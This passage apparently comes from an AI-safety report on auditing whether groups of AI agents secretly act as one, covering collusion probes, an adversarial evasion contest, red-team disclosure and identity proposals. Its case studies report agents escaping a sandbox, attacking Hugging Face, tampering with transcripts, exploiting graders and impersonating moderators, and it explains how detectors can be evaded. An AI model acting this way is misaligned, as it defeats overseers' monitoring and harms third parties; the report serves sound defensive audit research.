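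Other probes detect even less when the threshold is stricter. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of cases when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 19% when they allowed 1%.

The false-alarm rate may be higher in use than in the trial. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their better probe between committees and code reviews without resetting its threshold, the rate rose from the intended 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. At 4%, only about one alarm in 90 would be correct in the example above. The probe trained on free choices had its worst false alarms with honest agents that coordinated with each other, as a company's purchasing programs may do constantly.

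The probe's alarms are more reliable when the auditor already has grounds for suspicion. If one in ten systems that buy overpriced pumps has a hidden tie, about 83% of the alarms on such systems would be correct. The probe is therefore much better suited to following up a bad order than to screening every system a firm owns. A clean result is weaker evidence because the probe misses more than half of linked systems, so it would lower the chance of a hidden tie only from 10% to about 6%.

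### Letting the opposing team revise its system

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, August 2026) proposes a contest in which colluders can respond to a detector many times, instead of once as the warned colluders did with the probe. The paper describes the contest in detail, but its results tables contain placeholders instead of measurements, so it is a protocol and not yet evidence about any detector.

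The contest takes place on platforms, such as marketplaces, that agents from several companies share. The detector can use messages, tool calls and timing, but nobody can look inside another company's models. Before the contest, the defenders run the detector on honest agents and set the threshold so that only 1% or 0.1% of those runs score above it.

In each round, the opposing team runs its colluding agents, gets a suspicion score from the detector, and tries several changes. It keeps the version with the lowest score, provided that the agents still pass each other a minimum amount of information. Without that condition, the team could win by giving up collusion. The team may know everything about how the detector works, including its decision rule, but it never sees the honest runs used to set the threshold. Ghanem reasons that a determined attacker can study a published method but not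 a defender's private data.

The average AUROC over all rounds and the half-life summarise the contest. The half-life is the round by which the AUROC has fallen halfway from its starting value to 0.5. Suppose a detector starts at 0.90 and then scores 0.85, 0.80, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.55 in five rounds. Its average over those rounds is 0.70. Halfway from 0.90 to 0.5 is also 0.70, and the detector first falls below that in round three, which is its half-life. A company that saw only the starting value would think it had a good detector. The protocol also calls for the detection rate at each false-alarm limit, which the company needs more than either summary.

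Ghanem derives a ceiling on what any such detector can achieve. If ε is the relative entropy between honest and colluding behaviour, in nats, then

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2).

With a false-alarm rate of 1% and ε = 0.005, no detector can catch more than 6% of collusion from the same records. Sending more information usually increases ε, so the contest can measure how much information the agents still communicate once the detector is useless.

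An agency audit would need a different condition for the opposing team. Programs can act as one without exchanging messages, so requiring them to exchange a minimum amount of information would exclude some of the systems an auditor most needs to find. The referee can instead use the earlier check and require, in every round, that the linked programs still respond together when their hidden goal changes.

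The auditors should also be able to revise their tests between rounds, since the jailbreak attackers had an advantage because they faced a defence that never changed. Every round then needs newly built systems, both linked and innocent, because auditors who faced the same ones again might succeed by remembering them.

The result will hold only for opponents with powers similar to those of the opposing team in the test. Ghanem's opposing team can change its agents' instructions but cannot retrain them, and Taylor and colleagues did not let their red team train models against probes. A detector that works in either test could still fail against a vendor that trains its models to evade it. The auditors should state what the opposing team knew, what it could change and how long it had.

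### What red teams should publish

A red team's findings help other auditors, but they can also help people who want to mislead an audit. Rose and colleagues add that the audited systems might learn from these findings, because models can encounter public research in their training data or on the web.

Researchers differ on how much of this work to release. Taylor et al. and Sheshadri et al. released their planted models so that others could test new methods on them. Mohsin and Rahman share the models they trained to have a collusive goal only on request, but they published the training script and the recipe for the data. Other researchers can therefore check the work, but withholding the models would only delay someone with bad intentions. Ghanem plans to publish the detector and the test environments, but to share the most successful disguises and the program that finds them only with vetted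 researchers who sign an agreement.

Ghanem's division suits agency audits best. A company choosing an audit needs to know how many linked systems it caught in each round, how many innocent systems it flagged out of how many tested, and how the opposing team chose its attacks. The audit's report can include all of this without explaining how the winning system fooled the test. It should also include bad results, because a company that knows where a test fails is less likely to rely on it alone. For example, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, disclosed that a three-week attack on some of Anthropic's internal monitors had found several new vulnerabilities, some of which had not yet been fixed.

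Withholding the winning systems prevents outsiders from checking whether the opposing team really tried. A second team of vetted auditors could repeat part of the trial and publish its own error rates. The referee should also keep some planted systems permanently secret. Once a system is public, developers can tune their tests to it, and a high score on it is no longer evidence that a test would work on an unseen system.

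## What AI agents have been seen to do

Most of the linked programs in these trials coordinate because someone built or instructed them to. In August and September 2026, investigators published evidence about two large groups of OpenAI agents that had organised themselves. In both cases, it was fairly easy to see that the agents were connected but much harder to tell whether they amounted to one agent.

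### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 ended up sharing a message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the board.

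The board was the clearest evidence that the agents were connected. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there and addressed nearly 25,000 messages to particular agents. But each agent chose its own name, and any agent could post under any name, so a name didn't reliably identify who had written a message. Wijk and colleagues therefore traced posts back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded from a random sample of 100 messages that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

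After one of the agents accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this purpose. These signatures help an auditor work out which messages came from the same agent.

The agents also divided up the work. While it was active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The coordinator had taken over the notes of the board's founder, an agent with the same task but a smaller remaining budget. An auditor could count those two as colleagues or as one agent that continued in a new run.

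The best evidence of a common goal is that some agents took risks for the others. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass their work. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the rest information about the scorer. This resembles the twins who are content as long as either of them succeeds. However, several of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment removed it from its own work minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

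On this evidence, the 1,200 agents look more like a large, loosely organised team than a single agent. Most seem to have taken part in the shared research to get their own tasks to pass. They also broke their own agreements. Some ignored requests to leave shared files alone, and one announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. It makes more sense to treat them as a unit when asking who attacked Hugging Face, because over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage quickly joined in.

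Agents that share a model and a message board do not always act alike. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents. All of them ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and were told not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the automated grader, and others learned of it through a shared library and messages. Of the agents, 9% exploited the flaw, another 5% did so after hesitating, 24% refused and protested, and 62% never noticed it. An auditor who grouped agents by model or by message board would have put the agents that protested in the same group as those that cheated.

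### A second group on a public wiki

Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues found that AI agents left about 18,000 posts on a German-language wiki between May and early July 2026 (*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, 2026). The wiki had seen only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had to answer timed series of questions by looking up information online, and they used the wiki to trade answers.

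The evidence for grouping these agents was weaker, because the researchers could see only what the agents had posted. The writers replied to one another, wrote about the same tasks, and identified themselves as OpenAI agents. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies often use. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 different names among the posts. The number of agents could be higher or lower, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

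Von Arx and colleagues think this was "probably" a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Their reason, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), is that the agents on the wiki and the other newly found sites had permission to use the web, whereas the Hugging Face attackers had first escaped from a closed environment. The dates mostly fit there being two swarms. Edits to the wiki almost stopped on 22 June, with a few more on 1 and 2 July, and the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started on 7 July. But agents were still editing another of the sites, a chemistry teacher's wiki, in July.

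The permissions and the dates are both evidence that OpenAI launched the two groups separately, for different tasks. Neither shows whether the groups ran on the same model, or whether the later group had read anything the earlier one wrote. It seems reasonable to say that OpenAI probably launched the groups separately, but not that the groups probably had nothing in common.

A third case shows that outsiders can recognise a group long before they know what it is. On 11 and 12 May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a public library of software. Security companies soon treated the uploads as a single campaign but could not work out its purpose. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, attributed the uploads to OpenAI agents. A detector had classified the packages it examined as entirely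 AI-written, hundreds of package names contained "oai", and fifteen packages gave "oai" as their author. The label does not prove origin, because anyone could have used it to mislead investigators. If it is genuine, though, these agents displayed their connection openly.

### What an agency audit could have tested

Nobody appears to have run an agency audit on any of these records. The following assessment is this report's inference from what the investigators say the records contain.

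| Test | Hugging Face records | Wiki archive |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage across a boundary | Roughly possible, with added transcripts from agents that never used the board | Would need the agents' internal records |
| Synergy | Impractical, with one incident and 719,400 pairs of agents | Impractical for the same reasons |
| Changing the reward, or rewording messages | Possible only for the roughly 5% of agents that ran on a publicly available model | Would need the model and the original tasks |
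| Probes | Would need the agents' activations and innocent agents for comparison | Would need the same |

The leakage test is hard to apply here mainly because of how the investigators got their transcripts. OpenAI found most of them by searching for agents that had used the board, so the set contains almost no agents from outside the group, and the group would pass the test by default. The auditor would need a sample of the tens of thousands of agents that never found the board. The auditor would also need a reliable order of events, but the transcripts had no times for individual actions, although Wijk and colleagues reconstructed approximate ones.

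The unconnected agents would also show how much similarity to expect from agents that share only a model. On the board, two agents each set up a personal mailbox, about five hours apart, and Wijk and colleagues believe that the second did not get the idea from the first. If so, an auditor who took this shared habit as proof of contact would be wrong.

The same caution applies to deciding whether the two swarms were separate. Agents on the Hugging Face board began their messages with "zz", a wiki agent gave a backup page a name starting with "ZZZ", and a few RubyGems packages have names starting with "zz". The wiki agent chose its name because an administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the similarity does not show that the agents shared a code. OpenAI could run a better test with records it already has, by searching the July transcripts for visits to the wiki or text copied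 from it.

The most important test for telling how many agents there are would change the reward. The auditor would offer an agent the same risky experiment twice, once where it helps the other agents and once where it helps nobody. But about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. An auditor with only the transcripts could still compare agents that thought they had spoiled their chances with agents that did not. Similar rates of volunteering in the two groups would point to a common goal, while if nearly all the volunteers came from the first group, that would point to separate agents doing each other favours when they had nothing to lose.

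OpenAI accidentally ran something close to one of the other tests. On 6 July it replaced the server on which earlier agents had left messages, and it says this erased all the messages. By 8 July, newly launched agents had started two new message boards, so they did not need old messages on that server to restart the coordination. More likely causes are the model, its training and the tasks. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and one of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that agents had learned to collaborate in some kinds of training. The test was confounded, because OpenAI launched new agents at the same time as it replaced the server.

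### Coordination, false records and disguise

These cases show that AI agents coordinate in ways their operator did not approve. They can also do so without a message board and in much smaller groups. The code-checking game that Cahyono used, described earlier, comes from an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2026). Nobody asked the agents to collude, but in 94% of runs across ten models, both agents in a pair accepted work that the game's unworkable rule required them to reject. Sometimes they agreed on this openly, and in other runs one agent privately relaxed the rule.

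Private relaxation is the harder kind for an auditor to notice. Of the 45 colluding pairs that Cahyono saved, only nine began with an explicit agreement. An auditor searching the other 36 pairs' messages for a deal would have found none, although the agents weren't hiding one. Like Riedl's number-guessers, these agents could coordinate without arranging it, and the habit could continue after a partner was replaced. A better place to look is the agents' private reflections, where Shi and colleagues measured the relaxation.

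There is also good evidence that agents conceal particular acts. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% succeeded in places, so that the transcript showed a different command or result from the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the board's agents ran on, to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. An agency audit should use a model from another company to read transcripts, and prefer records that the agents cannot edit.

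Agents on the wiki also impersonated the site's moderators. This hides who wrote a post, and could lead an auditor to fail to count its writer as part of the group. But the wiki's known purpose was to help the agents with their tasks, and there is no sign that they had an auditor in mind.

None of these investigations or experiments reports a case in which components hid from a test of agency that they were acting as one agent. The agents that falsified transcripts were trying to hide how they had obtained an answer, and they left the board that connected them visible. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such hiding has never happened. Nobody was running such a test, and the investigators found these groups through the messages they left, so they would probably have missed a group without visible messages. The incidents also date from May to July 2026 and are no guide to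 newer models.

Still, the Hugging Face agents had several of the abilities that the disguise would require. They worked out what they thought an examiner would check, found a way to falsify the record it would read, and shared the method with each other. But they did this badly. They were trying to fool a scorer that read transcripts for signs of cheating, but no such scorer existed, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. They also discussed their plans openly in their private reasoning and left the steps they took to set up the false records visible in the transcripts.

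The agents had no reason to hide that they were a group. They tried to conceal that they had got an answer the wrong way, because they expected to lose marks for it. If agents expected a penalty for acting together, they might try to conceal that instead. An auditor can check for this by telling some test copies that the audit penalises joint action, telling others nothing, and comparing how openly the two sets coordinate.

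## Requiring proof that components are independent

All of the tests so far rely on the auditor to find a tie that someone may have hidden. The company with the pumps could instead require the operator to prove that there is none. The five purchasing programs would then count as one agent until whoever supplies them showed otherwise. This matters most when the evidence is thin, because an auditor who searches for ties and finds none may be tempted to report five agents. If the auditor asks for proof instead and gets none, the auditor has to report that, and the company learns that it can't rely on its second reviewer.

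### One party with many names

Separate names are little proof that components are independent. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers a computer that knows other parties only through their messages. It gives the same job to several of them to limit the harm one bad party can do, just as the company has two programs check its spending. This precaution is worthless if one party controls several of the names, which Douceur called a Sybil attack. He showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, such an attack is always possible, except under conditions that no large network can meet.

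Two strangers can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something that one could not do alone. The computer could, for example, send each of them a different puzzle and demand all the answers within a minute. But the puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so a party with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. If the weakest honest vendor has one server, a vendor with five can answer as five vendors. If the puzzles go out on different days, a single server can pass as any number of participants by solving the puzzles in turn.

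Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers does not help. If three vouchers are enough, a party that already has three accepted names can add as many more as it likes. Even honest vouchers can be fooled unless they all run their checks at the same moment. With twelve honest participants and three vouchers required, a party with the weakest possible machine can show a different name to each group of three in turn and get four names accepted. An auditor also cannot assume that all AI vendors have equal resources, because anyone can rent servers by the hour.

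Unlike Douceur's computer, an auditor can visit the data centre and read the contracts. But a trusted authority would solve less of the auditor's problem than of the computer's. As *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out, certification relies on an authority that gives each party exactly one identity. Even if the authority does this perfectly, certification shows only that five names belong to five parties, whose programs could still be carrying out one plan.

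### What the operator has to show

If two programs' decisions depend on each other, then either one program influences the other or something else influences both. An operator who wants to prove independence therefore has to account for every channel between the programs and every common cause. Let A and B be the two programs' decisions, and T everything the programs may legitimately share, such as the order itself and the approved messages. If there is no other tie,

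I(A ; B | T) = 0.

With more than two programs, independence has to hold for the whole group at once, because a rule such as XOR can make the group dependent even when every pair is independent.

However, the condition does not rule out shared blind spots, which the company also needs to know about. Two identical reviewers that always give the same answer to the same order have no hidden tie and meet the condition perfectly, because anyone who knows the order can already work out both answers.

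Shared blind spots are easier to test for. Suppose the auditor slips 300 faulty orders into the queue and each reviewer misses 30. If their errors are independent, about 3 orders will get past both, and if the reviewers are identical, all 30 will. If 3 get past both, the company can be about 95% confident that the pair's true miss rate is below 2.6%, compared with about 10% for one reviewer alone. Some of the faulty orders should be overpriced ones from the pump maker, because two reviewers that secretly serve it might approve those and catch everything else.

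To rule out hidden ties, the auditor needs access that only the operator can give:

| What the operator provides | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Who runs each program, and who can stop it or change its instructions | A hidden controller |
| Each program's model, weights and training history | A goal or code that the programs learned in training |
| Every memory and file that the programs can read or write | A stored agreement, or messages left in a shared file |
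| Accounts, passwords, keys, and who receives the money | One party behind several accounts, or a common reward |
| Complete, signed and numbered logs of each program's private inputs and messages | A code that the messages alone would not reveal |

The logs have to pair each message with the information the program had when sending it. They should also include any keys and random numbers the program used, since a shared secret key can make even paired records look innocent. A fixed message format would reduce how much the auditor has to check.

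*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user, the agent and any outside service each keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. An auditor could then trace a pump order from an employee's request, through the program that placed it, to the supplier's records. The records would normally be stored separately from the agent, because an agent's own log is not proof to a third party. During the Hugging Face incident, for example, agents altered their transcripts. But the scheme records only the interactions that participants report, so if two programs used an unlisted channel, there would at best be a gap in the records.

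Whether an auditor can get all this depends on where the programs run. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or the environment may be open, with no central authority. In the first setting, the company can write these demands into its contracts with the vendors of its own programs. In a shared marketplace it can demand only what the rules provide for, and on the open internet it may have no one to ask.

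### Agent identifiers and agent markets

Several proposals would make some of this information routinely available. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The identifier could link to any instances that created this one and any that it created. If the negotiator had started the reviewer, the auditor would see the connection. If the company running the instances combines several into a composite system, that system would get its own identifier, linked to those of its parts.

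Users can easily avoid the links. They can connect two instances with their own software without the companies that run the instances noticing, copy one instance's conversation into another by hand, or lend an identifier to someone else. Even if everyone uses identifiers honestly, counting them doesn't give the number of agents, because one agent that worked through a thousand sessions would have a thousand valid identifiers.

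In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) also propose tying an agent to a legal person who can answer for it, and issuing certificates that describe how the agent works. Tying agents to legal persons would help to reveal a common owner. Certifying that agents are independent would be much harder, because the certificate would have to cover whether an agent has interacted with a particular other agent, which the paper gives as an example of a fact that may be impractical or invasive to certify.

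Certifiers can also fail to do their job. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Operators with something to hide might likewise be the most eager to buy a certificate that their components are independent.

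The most ambitious proposal, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), argues that general AI may first appear as a network of narrower agents that pool their skills. It proposes that such agents trade in a controlled market. Each agent, and any agent it helped to create, would need an unforgeable identifier tied to its verified legal owner. A ledger that nobody could rewrite would record transactions and decisions. Monitors would search the network for circular payments, price-fixing among supposedly independent agents, and stable groups that exchange a lot of information. The monitors' exact thresholds would stay secret so that agents could not learn to stay just below them.

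In such a market, an auditor could see that one firm owned both the orderer and the reviewer, or that the pump maker was paying both vendors. But a map of contacts would miss copies of one model that act alike without contact. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market. A search for suspicious prices might detect those high prices without showing whether the sellers had a common plan. The market also needs a central directory, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever captured it could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

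They describe many of their measures as undeveloped, and progress in 2026 has been mostly on identity. In February, NIST (2026) published a concept paper that asked how organisations should identify agents and audit their actions. The project is still collecting comments and has not yet produced a draft project description, according to *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a web page by NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge.

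The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has moved slowly too. It declined a proposal for a session on agent auditing in July (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). The subject got a session at the IETF's later meeting in San Francisco (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz remains an individual draft with no official standing.

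Agent Name Service is closer to practical use. The Linux Foundation adopted it as a project in November, with the support of eleven organisations, and developers can already try the software. The published specifications are drafts, according to the service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. The service ties an agent's name to an internet domain and lets others check that the registration is current and that the agent holds the right key. This helps against impostors, but it doesn't prove that agents are independent, because one operator can register five domains and hold five keys.

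### How the law looks behind separate companies

Courts and regulators have long had to decide whether to treat separate companies as one. EU competition law does so when the companies form a single economic entity. If a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the courts presume that the parent has a decisive influence over it. The European Commission can then fine the parent for the subsidiary's part in a cartel without proving that the parent gave any orders, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2009). The parent can rebut the presumption by showing that the subsidiary decides its own conduct on the market, though parents rarely succeed. The burden of proof falls on the parent because it has the evidence, while outsiders can seldom see who makes decisions inside a group.

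Takeover rules can also treat investors as one even if they own no part of each other. In Britain, anyone who acquires 30% of the votes in a listed company must normally offer to buy out the other shareholders. Five cooperating investors with 7% each could otherwise avoid this by posing as strangers. The Takeover Code therefore adds together the holdings of people "acting in concert", meaning those who cooperate to gain control through any formal or informal agreement or understanding. It presumes that certain closely related parties, such as a parent company and its subsidiaries, are acting in concert until they show otherwise.

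Neither rule applies to parties merely because they behave alike. EU courts accept parallel behaviour as proof of collusion only if there is no other plausible explanation. So if two sellers use copies of one model, and the copies arrive at the same price independently, the sellers would probably escape both rules. A search for contacts between them would also miss them.

### A presumption for AI systems

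A presumption for AI systems could not copy the ownership rule, because the company with the pumps controls all five of its programs, so they would count as one agent by definition. The company should worry about control by somebody else. It could presume that two programs are one agent if the same outside party can change both programs' instructions, if both can write to the same private memory, or if both serve a party that profits from their decisions. The supplier would then have to rebut the presumption with the evidence in the table above, and the company would treat the two programs as one until it did.

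Requiring proof of independence would give operators less reason to hide a link between components, because missing evidence would count against them. It would also give vendors a reason to build programs with separate keys, separate memories and complete logs, so that they could prove the programs were independent.

The strongest objection is that a careless rule about outside control would link every program that runs on the same hosted model, including those of honest users, because the developer can change the model for all its customers at once. If a hundred unrelated firms used one model, the rule would presume ties between all 4,950 pairs. In competition law, treating rival sellers as one could even excuse them from the ban on cartels, which does not cover agreements within a single economic entity. A shared model should therefore lead to a test for shared blind spots, and only control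 over particular programs should lead to a presumption that they are one agent.

Proof is also expensive, and a small vendor may not be able to afford the logs, let alone the tests. A developer may refuse to let an auditor inspect its weights. The company can limit the cost by asking for proof only where it relies on two programs being separate, as it does with a buyer and its reviewer.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the most useful logs contain what each program privately knew. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. A record of that request reveals far more than a list of the websites the agent visited. Identifiers that work across many services would also let others link a person's activities on those services. A service can often check that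 an agent has permission to act without learning who gave that permission, and an auditor could confirm that two programs have different controllers without publishing the controllers' names. But someone still has to hold the underlying records, which thieves or governments may want.

These costs are reasonable when a company buys programs to check each other's spending, but much harder to justify for a personal assistant that books holidays. Chan, Kolt and their colleagues would similarly require identifiers mainly where AI systems can do a lot of harm, such as in large financial transactions.

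### What an audit report should contain

The auditor needs a way to report partial results, because few operators will provide everything. If each program belongs to exactly one agent, there are 52 ways to divide five programs into agents, from a single agent to five separate ones. Each finding rules some of them out. Proof that the orderer and the payment reviewer act as one agent leaves 15 possibilities. Further proof that the fraud checker is separate from those two leaves 10.

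A report on the purchasing programs might look like this:

| Part of the report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether the two reviewing programs are real checks on the orderer |
| Access given | Instructions, memories and signed logs for all five programs; no weights or training data |
| Tests run | Leakage, redirected income, reworded messages, 300 faulty orders |
| Thresholds | Leakage from 0.01 to 1 bit; false-alarm rate of 1%, measured on 300 innocent systems |
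| Opponent assumed | A vendor that knows the methods but has not trained its model against them |
| Groupings found | The orderer and the payment reviewer both serve the pump maker's income; the fraud checker does not |
| Groupings not excluded | 10 of 52: the supplier finder and the negotiator could each belong with either side, with each other, or alone |
| Verdict | Several agents: at least two and at most four |

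The auditor should base the verdict on which groupings of the five programs have not been ruled out. The verdict is "one agent" if the only grouping left is all five together, and it must then also name their common goal. It is "several" if that grouping has been ruled out, and "undetermined" otherwise. A test that finds no tie between programs rules out a grouping only if it would very probably have found a tie that existed, so many honest audits will end with "undetermined". In that case, the company should treat its reviewers as a single check.

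The report also needs an expiry date. A vendor can update a model after the audit, and a new shared file or payment can link programs that were separate when the auditor tested them. The operator should have to report such changes, and the auditor should repeat the affected tests.
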